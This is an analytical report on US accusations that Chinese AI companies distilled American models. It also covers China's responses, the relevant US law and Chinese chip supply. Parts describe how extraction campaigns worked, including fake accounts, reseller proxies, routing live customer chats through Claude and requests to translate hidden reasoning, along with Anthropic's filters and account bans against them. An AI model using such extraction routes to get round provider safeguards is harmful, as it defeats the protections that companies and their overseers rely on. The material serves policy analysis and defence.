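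The accusations mix four claims: that the traffic occurred, that the named companies were behind it, that it improved their models, and that the Chinese state directed it. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others.

The traffic very likely occurred, because an AI company can see the queries that reach its own servers, and several companies have reported the same kind of activity. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected distillation originating in China, according to ASIS International. House investigators found the resellers advertising openly on Taobao.

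Anthropic's later counts were much higher:

- In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported.
- In September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to ThePrint.
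- That month it also attributed more than 23 million to Moonshot, nearly seven times the February figure. This comes from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so adding them together could count some exchanges twice. Either the traffic rose steeply over the summer, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier exchanges to Alibaba.

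Establishing who sent the queries is harder, because a reseller's network hides its customers and an internet address may identify only the reseller. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in the names because it combined several kinds of evidence. It also says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. A match with one employee's public profile could be a coincidence, but matches with several senior staff, together with timing that fits a product launch, would be hard to explain that way.

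Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check any of this. It has reasons to keep the records private, such as protecting customers and not revealing to copiers how it detects them. But the public has to trust Anthropic's judgment about the most contested part of the case.

A campaign of 13 million exchanges costs enough that MiniMax's managers would probably have known about it. But a few DeepSeek researchers could have produced that company's 150,000 exchanges on their own initiative, and tracing the accounts to them does not establish who approved the work.

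The three agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) in addition to the three companies Anthropic had named in February. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. This is a formal government finding, but it may not be independent of Anthropic's claims. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report with the new counts, says the company shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

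The agencies' list also includes dates that cannot be right as written. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data from several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But R1 came out in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

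Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot did not need a proxy account to use it. The list mixes models that a Chinese company could use freely with models it could reach only by evading restrictions.

The agencies also say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and review its own software. That would break Anthropic's restrictions on Chinese customers, but it would count as distillation only if MiniMax trained a model on the results. Some of the 13 million exchanges could have been ordinary programming work, and Anthropic has not published a breakdown that would rule this out.

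In September Anthropic described a different method. It alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent their customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on its replies, according to ThePrint. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information. Customers ask more varied questions than a script does, so this traffic would be harder to detect by looking for repeated prompts.

### Did copying improve the Chinese models?

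The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in the February disclosure look too few to explain much of its progress. At 2,000 to 25,000 tokens each, they total 0.3 to 3.75 billion tokens, well below what Lambert's team used to fine-tune Olmo 3. They also number less than a fifth of the samples DeepSeek used to train its smaller distilled models.

A small collection can still be useful if the examples are well chosen, as with s1. DeepSeek could also have used Claude's grades to test a training method before building its own grader. Anthropic counted only what it detected on Claude, and DeepSeek may have collected more from other companies. But Anthropic did not say when DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude took place or which DeepSeek models they had improved.

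The doubt about volume does not apply to Alibaba. Under the same range of assumptions, 151 million exchanges would contain between 0.3 and 3.8 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally need for fine-tuning. Much of this may be repetition, because a program working on a long task resends the earlier conversation with each new query. The rest could still be a very large training set.

Independent researchers mostly accept that distillation helps, but some, such as Toner and Millidge, doubt that it is the main reason for China's progress. When Anthropic made its accusation, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, since American developers distill models too.

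Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in their accusations. Chinese developers compete with them on price, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls, which would restrict those rivals. It wrote that people wrongly take China's rapid progress as proof that the controls do not work, when that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. An estimate of how much Chinese companies copied therefore also supports the case for the controls.

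But Anthropic also loses money by turning copiers away, because they pay for their queries. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news summary of Anthropic's October statement, reports that the company gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic. Anthropic therefore has less reason to exaggerate the problem than its rivalry with Chinese companies alone would suggest.

On 17 November, Reuters published evidence that did not depend on the American companies, drawn from more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The report, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes distillation spreading from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Researchers used American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies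 wrote software to collect this material automatically, and specialist workers prepared it for training.

Three of the projects show how the technique developed:

- In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a large Qwen model further.
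- In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.
- In February 2026 researchers from the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

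Neither the university nor the two companies responded to Reuters, but their researchers had named the American models in their own papers. This is stronger evidence of use than a competitor's accusation.

The review shows that Chinese developers know how to train on the outputs of American models and have found it worthwhile, but the papers do not confirm large secret campaigns. A project with 10,750 examples is far smaller than one with 151 million exchanges, and a researcher who names GPT-4o in a paper is not hiding its use. As Reuters noted, distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models.

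A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese teams because it saves scarce computing power. An American model can answer a difficult question once, and a Chinese team can then use that answer repeatedly in training. But the Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

Reuters reported conflicting views on how much distillation contributed to China's best models. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason these models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design were equally important. The three agencies support Washington's view, calling distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. They infer this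 from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect a great deal of data without depending on it.

### Anthropic's safeguards in October

On 12 October Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) bases this estimate on "early evidence". A quotation in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the number of "reasoning tokens" fell. Distillers who can no longer get Claude's reasoning may still collect its final answers.

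Anthropic focused on reasoning because of its own experiment. It trained a student model on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8, and the student solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Training on summaries of the traces gave a score of 71.8%, so the full reasoning added 8.6 points. The experiment does not show how much of the 71.8% was due to Claude, but it makes it more plausible that Chinese companies could gain a lot from full traces.

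许 describes three layers of protection:

- Anthropic restricted access to the reasoning. API accounts created after 31 August cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, which stops a copier from rewriting it and trying repeatedly to get the protected text. Older Claude models also cannot read the newer ones' reasoning.
- Automatic filters look for attempts at extraction, such as a request to translate Claude's previous reasoning into another language. Anthropic says they wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 requests.
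- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for requests that the filters block, so failed attempts cost money.

Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data. Its estimate of the overall reduction is limited because it can measure only the copying it detects. If a copier found a route Anthropic hadn't noticed, the safeguards would look more successful.

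### The delay to GLM-5.5

Reuters' sources in China gave the first outside evidence that the safeguards were working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), published on 26 November, reports that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Two people said the company had planned to release it that month, and one of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

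Z.AI did not immediately respond. The three American agencies had already said that it had distilled billions of tokens of data from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, and Anthropic had said that it had copied leading American models' cybersecurity skills.

A delay can be better evidence of dependence than a count of exchanges, because a company may have thrown away most of what it collected. If the company loses access and its next model then arrives late, it probably needed the missing answers for something it could not quickly do by other means. A developer that used distillation only to save a little money could have continued with its own data. The timing is also consistent with this, since Anthropic introduced its main restrictions between late August and October.

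Yet several other things could explain the delay. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.AI used to build GLM-5.4, a stopgap it released on 23 November. A larger model needs more computing power, which Chinese companies lack, and more can go wrong in building it. Z.AI has also begun using its own data centre with Chinese chips, and moving work to new hardware often takes longer than planned.

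The new American limits on overseas computing power are less likely to have caused the original delay, because they took effect only on 19 November, by which time the model would have had to be nearly ready. One of Reuters' sources expected them to delay the model further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The delay was also short when Reuters reported it, with four days of November left. Only one anonymous person connected it to the safeguards, and an employee on a late project may rather blame an American company than a colleague. It would help to know when the work slowed down, because a delay in pretraining would suggest a problem with computing power or engineering, while one in fine-tuning would be consistent with a shortage of answers from American models.

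Moonshot's experience makes the explanation more credible. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's latest models instead, as Constantin reported. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond. OpenAI had also accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning.

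If this account is right, Moonshot still wanted answers from American models enough to look for new sources, but it did not need them from any one company. Anthropic had warned in October that copiers would do this unless other developers improved their defences. Reuters' sources also expected the gap between Moonshot's major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. That forecast concerns Moonshot's dependence on rented chips and is not evidence about distillation, although it is sometimes mentioned together with the safeguards.

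### Did the Chinese state direct it?

The claim that the Chinese state directed the companies has the least support of the four. The three agencies wrote only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The government could have known what the companies were doing without ordering it, and the agencies were not certain that it knew. Beijing almost certainly knew of the allegation after Washington made it publicly in April 2026, so the agencies' judgment matters mainly for the earlier period, going back to late 2024.

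Anthropic's evidence about censorship does not show that officials told DeepSeek to copy Claude either. DeepSeek used its accounts to ask Claude for safe replacements for questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Chinese developers have to follow censorship rules whether or not an official tells them to copy an American model.

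In August a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems for defence purposes. The findings add support to Washington's fear that copied abilities will reach the armed forces, but they concern the researchers' own projects, not state orders to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

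Reuters' November review came closest to testing the claim because it included government documents. In those documents, Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but does not tell companies to distill American models. A company could follow that advice by distilling its own model, as DeepSeek did with R1.

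## How did China answer the distillation charge?

Chinese officials rejected the charge in April, July and September 2026, but they did not say whether Chinese companies had used proxy accounts to reach American models. They mostly defended distillation as a technique and questioned Washington's reasons for objecting to it.

### The official replies

On 24 April, the day after Kratsios issued NSTM-4, a Bloomberg reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun to comment. Guo called the allegations "groundless" and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to the ministry's official English version, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026*. He also urged the United States to "respect facts, discard bias" and stop trying to contain Chinese science and technology.

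Several news reports said Guo accused Washington of a smear. He used the word in Chinese, but the official English version omits it. The bilingual text in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026) has 污蔑抹黑, literally "slander and smear". AFP's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026) translated this as "a slanderous smear", and Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) as "smear and defamation".

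Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." and attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, O'Brien reported the same day.

The Bloomberg reporter had asked about theft by "China", but Kratsios had accused organisations based mainly in China. Guo could therefore deny the charge without ruling out that private companies had copied American models on their own. He did not mention proxy accounts, jailbreaking or any particular company, and neither did Liu in the remarks O'Brien quotes.

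In July the dispute turned to Moonshot AI, which had released Kimi K3 on the 16th. Embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called Kratsios's accusation against the company entirely unfounded, according to TVB News' *Top US tech official says China Moonshot AI stole from US Fable* (2026). Moonshot gave a more specific answer than the officials had. It told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that K3's better performance came from original changes to the model's architecture, as Baptista reported for Reuters.

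The Ministry of Commerce also responded on 27 July, after senior American officials threatened sanctions. Its spokesperson said in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and amounted to "AI hegemonism". CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). CSET noted that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. These positions are consistent if the ministry meant that Chinese companies distill American models only in ordinary, permitted ways, but it did not say so.

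The fullest reply came on 9 September, the day after the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology". She also told Washington to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China", according to the ministry's official English version, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*.

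The Commerce Ministry issued a longer statement that day, translated in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry offered to discuss AI risks in the dialogue the two presidents had agreed to hold, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

Stan writes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) that the Foreign Ministry did not address the allegations against each company, the account of how the companies routed their queries, or the claim that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. As far as Stan knew, the companies had not addressed these points either.

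Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in China's state-run Global Times, made the fair objection that the three agencies had provided no evidence. The agencies described methods and named models, but outsiders could not check the records behind them. It has since become harder to maintain that the charge has no factual basis, because in some of the papers Reuters reviewed in November, Alibaba's own researchers describe training on answers from OpenAI's models.

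### Distillation by American companies

The Commerce Ministry calls distillation "a neutral technical means used by global model companies", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). American companies use it, sometimes on each other's closed models. Sokhansanj (2026) reports in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that Elon Musk testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". xAI has also accused Chinese developers of distillation attacks.

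Fudan University's centre for AI governance, in Shanghai, gives two academic examples in *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026): Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, early chatbots that learned from text produced by OpenAI's models. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, mention a news report that a prominent researcher had left Google because it trained on text from GPT-4. Google denied having trained its chatbot on ChatGPT data.

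China's evidence that Americans distill Chinese models is thinner. The Commerce Ministry said in September that American companies had disclosed "extensive distillation" in their own research reports, but it named neither the companies nor the reports. Fudan's example is Composer 2, a Cursor model that Anysphere built on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. Anysphere didn't mention Moonshot in its promotion until developers found the name of a Kimi model in the software's responses. A Cursor employee later said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

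Anysphere was slow to give credit, but further training Kimi's weights is not distillation, and Moonshot had published them for others to use. The Commerce Ministry itself stresses that American companies can use Chinese open models, which weakens the comparison with using a false identity to query a closed model.

xAI is a better example for China, because OpenAI's models were closed and its terms restrict such use. The House bill on model extraction would punish only foreign offenders. If a Chinese company and an American one broke the same terms in the same way, the Chinese company could face sanctions, while OpenAI would have to deal with the American one by suspending its accounts or suing. The ministry's complaint about double standards is justified to that extent. But Musk did not say that xAI had used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and a common technique does not excuse an unusual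 way of getting the data.

### Does Chinese research explain the progress?

Fudan accepts that distillation can be a shortcut but argues that it cannot replace deeper innovation. A copier sees a model's answers but learns nothing directly about its architecture or how to run it efficiently. Chinese developers have done much of their best-known work on these problems. For example, DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention saves memory by compressing the information a model keeps about earlier text, and its Sparse Attention saves computing by having the model draw on only part of that text. Fudan also lists DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only some of a model's weights for each token, although Google researchers had used that approach in language models by 2017.

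DeepSeek published these methods, so other engineers can examine and test them, and Washington has not accused it of taking them from an American API. The methods are good evidence that Chinese models are not mere copies, but they do not disprove the distillation charge, because a company can design an efficient model and then train it on Claude's answers. Moonshot's explanation of K3 has the same weakness, since architectural changes could account for part of the improvement and distillation for another part.

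The Commerce Ministry instead points to timing, saying that Chinese companies release their models very soon after the American ones and already lead in some abilities. Copying a newly released American model would be difficult if the Chinese model were nearly finished. But a developer can collect answers from earlier versions for months and switch quickly when a new one appears, as MiniMax reportedly did within 24 hours. Fine-tuning also comes late in a model's development. The ministry's case would be stronger if it compared the release dates of a particular pair of models with the dates when the Chinese company prepared its training data.

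Fudan also points to the popularity of Chinese models. Developers had built more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family by spring 2026, compared with 27,000 from Meta's Llama. Those figures show that developers find Qwen useful, which would be true however Alibaba had trained it.

One of Fudan's forecasts suggests that distillation matters more than the rest of its argument implies. Fudan expects American measures to cause a short-term rise in the cost of late-stage training and a shortage of high-quality synthetic data, meaning training text written by models. Developers would face that shortage only if they had been using a lot of such text. In the longer term, Fudan thinks the measures could push developers to innovate faster.

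### Is the charge a pretext for containment?

American officials have given China some grounds for suspicion. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration had previously considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List because of the risks of open-source models. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the list was an option for dealing with distillation. Officials who already wanted to restrict these companies could welcome distillation as a second reason. Bessent also said in September, in remarks Chen and Li quote from Breitbart, that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". He was talking about the AI race in general, and most listeners would conclude that he cared about more than violations of terms of service.

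Fudan also sees a commercial motive, arguing that American companies want the government to protect their investment in training from cheaper rivals. Yet this explanation implies that the companies do face the economic harm they complain of.

Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Global Times that Washington forcibly links companies' technical work to the Chinese government and military. He has a point about the government, since the three agencies claimed only that it was probably aware of the campaigns. The evidence for a military link is stronger, since Reuters found papers by military researchers in August.

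The Commerce Ministry also objects to the rules that Chinese companies broke, accusing some American AI companies of abusing their market position by writing "broad geographic restrictions" into their user agreements. Under Anthropic's restrictions, a Chinese developer with an ordinary commercial use for Claude has no legitimate way to buy access, which may explain some of the demand for resellers. But the leading American companies forbid customers everywhere to train competing models on the answers, so the geographic restrictions do not explain that practice.

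We can't tell from any of these motives whether the copying took place, but they are a reason to ask for better evidence and to judge each penalty by the conduct it punishes.

### What American law forbids

China's Commerce Ministry says the charge has no basis in law, while American officials call the same conduct theft. The law fully supports neither position, because it treats the data, the contract and access to the computer system separately.

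| Legal claim | Who can bring it | What they have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms of service | the AI company | the developer accepted the terms and broke them | a developer who bought the answers from a reseller may have accepted nothing |
| Copyright infringement | the copyright owner | it owns a copyright, and the developer copied protected material | no human wrote the model's answers |
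| Trade secret theft | the AI company or federal prosecutors | the information was secret, its owner took reasonable care of it, and the developer obtained it improperly | any customer can see ordinary answers |
| Unauthorised computer access | the AI company or federal prosecutors | the developer entered a system, or part of one, that was closed to it | breaking the terms of service is not normally enough |

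Breach of contract is the easiest claim to describe, but winning in court is harder. Hulse, Newby and colleagues, in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, think unauthorised distillation would probably break the teacher model's terms. Yet Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that AI companies had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms. Federal copyright law can override a contract that creates something like a copyright in material nobody owns, and a ban on using a model's answers may do that. A contract also generally binds only the people who made it, and Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* lists this among the gaps in the law. An American company would have to connect the Chinese developer to the reseller's accounts to rely on the terms.

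Philipp (2026) concludes in *From Prompt to Clone* that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law. Distillation does not copy the model's software, and American law does not grant copyright in text without sufficient human authorship.

Lawyers disagree most about trade secrets. Sokhansanj doubts that ordinary answers qualify, since anyone with an account can get them. legallayer, in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, replies that American law lets people take apart a product they own, but an API customer has only a conditional licence. On that view, fake accounts and disguised queries are "improper means" of obtaining a secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* suggests that the secret might be everything the model has learned, taken together, which its owner offered only through controlled access.

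An appeals court came close to the problem once, in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, when it allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of life insurance quotes that anyone could look up online. Sokhansanj thinks the ruling does not cover distillation, because the quotes came from a private database and the case also involved copied code. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, said the courts had not explicitly decided the question.

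Sokhansanj made one exception, writing in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full reasoning chains that the company keeps private. He saw no evidence of that. Two months later the NSA, CISA and FBI listed extracting models' reasoning among the Chinese companies' tactics. An American company would have a much better trade secret claim if it could prove that a developer had recovered its model's real hidden reasoning. Proof that the developer had obtained a plausible imitation, written by the model on request, would help less.

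The law that best fits the alleged conduct is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans entering a computer system without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to enter a system does not break this law just by using the system for a forbidden purpose. A customer who breaks Anthropic's terms by training a model on Claude's answers is therefore probably not liable under it, but someone who returns under a false identity after Anthropic has closed their account may be. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions for entering other people's credentials on a public website to extract protected records.

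The ministry's position is therefore strong on copyright, but weak if it means that the law permits everything Anthropic and the agencies described. A plaintiff or prosecutor would still have to prove who was behind the accounts, and might then struggle to enforce a judgment in China. The US government can impose some penalties without winning such a case. The label "theft" also has legal consequences, because the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act provides for sanctions over stolen trade secrets.

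### The American companies' own training data

Henderson and Lemley raise a version of Klaassen's objection that American AI companies trained on other people's work without permission, but their terms forbid others to do the same to them. Fudan makes the same point, using Anthropic as its example. A group of authors sued the company for allegedly downloading about 7 million pirated books, and in September 2025 it agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion. When Anthropic accused the Chinese companies five months later, Musk wrote, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??"

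Defenders of the American companies reply that the Chinese campaigns involved deception and enormous scale. Scale is a weak argument because the American companies' own models also learned from enormous amounts of other people's text. Deception is a better one, since reading a public web page doesn't involve opening thousands of accounts under false names or returning after a ban. But taking books from a pirate library is also wrongful, and the authors had the stronger complaint in one respect, because they owned copyrights in their books, which AI companies generally don't have in their models' answers.

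In June 2025 the court in the authors' case ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but it let the claims about pirated copies go ahead. If American officials applied the same reasoning to Chinese companies, they would concentrate on the fraudulent accounts and say less about the training. Sokhansanj recommends much the same policy. He warns that if the leading companies can learn from everyone else but stop others from learning from their models, control of AI will become more concentrated.

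### Points the two sides share

Both governments accept distillation as a legitimate technique. Kratsios called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models, and the three agencies describe distillation as useful in research.

Chinese developers openly acknowledge using distillation. DeepSeek said in January 2025 that it had used distillation to train V3, and in April 2026 that it had trained V4 using ten teacher models, according to Asia Times. A company can use its own models as teachers, so it remains unclear how far Chinese companies also relied on American models and how they got access to them.

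Nobody disputes that American companies build on Chinese open-weight models. The Commerce Ministry cites nearly 200 American startups that asked Washington not to cut off their access, and Bessent has said the administration supports open-source AI.

Neither side disputes that the American companies' terms restrict who may use their models and what users may do with the answers, though the ministry calls some of those terms unfair. Kratsios and Fudan also agree, for opposite reasons, that distillation alone cannot reproduce everything a frontier model can do.

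## How close is Chinese AI to withstanding American restrictions?

On 29 April 2026, two days after China ordered the reversal of the Manus sale, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou that the country's AI industry had to be able to withstand foreign attempts to hold it back. By December it had only partly reached that goal. Chinese companies were building competitive models, but some of the best reportedly still depended on American chips outside China.

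### What Ding said

Xinhua's official English summary lists five aims for Chinese AI:

- innovate independently and rely on China's own technology;
- put AI to use throughout the economy;
- get companies along the AI supply chain to work together more closely;
- cooperate with other countries on computing power, data and talent;
- strengthen regulation so that AI stays safe and under human control.

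The first aim attracted the most attention abroad, partly because of how it was translated. In Xinhua's version, the industry must forge its own path "to withstand any external pressure or attempts at suppression". Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026), a consultancy's briefing that cites the Chinese government's website, reports that Ding wants "the confidence to withstand any containment or suppression". Semafor's *China doubles down on pledge for AI self-reliance* (2026) also used this stronger wording.

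"External pressure" could come from anywhere, whereas Chinese officials use "containment" for what they see as an American strategy. Guo Jiakun had used it that way five days earlier when he responded to the distillation charge. The milder English suited a government that was about to host Trump, though a translator may simply have preferred it. Trivium also quotes Ding as calling for "full-chain breakthroughs in core technologies", which is not in Xinhua's summary.

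Most of Ding's speech repeated what Xi had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, a year before. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the official account of that meeting, the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. Xi called for self-reliance, practical applications, international cooperation and safety. He wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software, and to build an "autonomously controllable" system from them. The account does not mention foreign containment or suppression, but Ding said publicly that self-reliance had to be strong enough to resist them.

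China's new five-year plan, published in March 2026, had moved in the same direction. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of experts' comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, notes that the earlier plan predates Washington's sweeping chip controls. The new one focuses more on removing bottlenecks, and treats chips, cloud services, models and applications as parts of one system. According to Triolo, it puts less weight on any single target for chips. So neither the plan's chip policy nor Ding's speech gives an obvious figure for judging whether China has succeeded.

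### Why so few H200s reached China

China could have bought more American chips in 2026 than it did. Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had arranged for the company to sell H200s to China through the United States, which would collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing policy to match. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chip exports to China. A chip qualified only if its total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions,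 multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so it qualified. The newer B200 did not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

Nvidia restarted H200 production in March after receiving Chinese orders, and Tencent indicated it would buy. But according to Lutnick, none had been sold by late April. The Global Times blamed Nvidia for demanding full, nonrefundable payment in advance, which it considered unfair when American policy was so unpredictable. Trivium instead blamed Beijing for refusing to let the chips in.

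Later events fit Trivium's explanation better. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance according to Reuters' sources, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports". Larger deliveries followed only after Beijing began issuing import licences case by case. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* identifies ByteDance and Tencent as the first recipients, although Kessler had already mentioned a very small number of shipments.

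Even then, Beijing limited how useful the chips could be. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware, that meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington had no separate reason to keep the chips there.

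Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from its Hopper range, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, fewer than the reported allowance for one company. The sales made up only about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, 2026).

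Nvidia then stopped selling AI chips to China. On 17 November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company's forecast included no more of these sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang, who had stepped down the week before, had long argued for selling to China and in April called conceding that market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia was also setting up a board committee on national security and export controls.

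For Chinese buyers, the supply took eight months to start properly and then lasted about three months. Global Times was right that American chips were an unreliable purchase, but Beijing's own restrictions were in force for much of the time the chips were available.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. It plans to release a new AI chip each year for three years, doubling the computing power each time, according to Çıtak (2026) in *China launches $295 billion drive to boost AI self-reliance*.

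According to Huawei's own figures, announced in September 2025, the Ascend 950 can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's H200. The Ascend 960, due in late 2027, would match the H200, and the Ascend 970, due a year later, would come close to the B200. Nvidia's customers were using H200s in 2024, so Huawei would be more than three years behind on the speed of a single chip even if it met every deadline.

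A data centre can partly make up for slower chips by connecting more of them, but it then uses more electricity and needs more networking equipment. China is well placed to supply the extra electricity. Jeremy Wallace, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, writes in DigiChina's collection that China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in the latest year.

Huawei's limited output is a bigger problem. In June 2025 Kessler estimated that it could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. His department had an interest in showing that its controls worked, and output has probably grown since. But if each of the ten companies cleared by May 2026 had received 100,000 H200s, together they would have had a million chips faster than Huawei's, five times Kessler's upper limit for its 2025 production.

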